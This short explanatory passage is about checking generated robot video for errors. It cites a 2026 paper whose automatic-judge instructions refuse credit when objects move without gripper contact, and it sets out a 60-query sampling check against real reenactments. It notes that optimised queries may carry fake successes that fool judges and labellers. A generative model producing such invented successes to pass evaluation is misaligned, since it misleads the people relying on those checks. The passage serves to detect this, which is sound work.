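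Clear instructions can help judges catch some errors in generated video. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) tells an automatic judge that the video may show an invented success. The judge must not give the robot credit if an object moves when the gripper is only near it, or reaches its goal only after the gripper has let go. Human labellers could follow the same rules. They would notice a block that slides by itself, but would probably miss a glass that stays upright when it should fall.

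A designer has to compare generated clips with real events to find such errors. A robot can repeat the actions from a sample of queries, with props replacing people and fragile objects in the dangerous ones. If 60 randomly chosen queries all match reality, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of queries of that kind are false. The sample should come from the optimised queries that labellers will see, since ordinary clips may contain far fewer errors.
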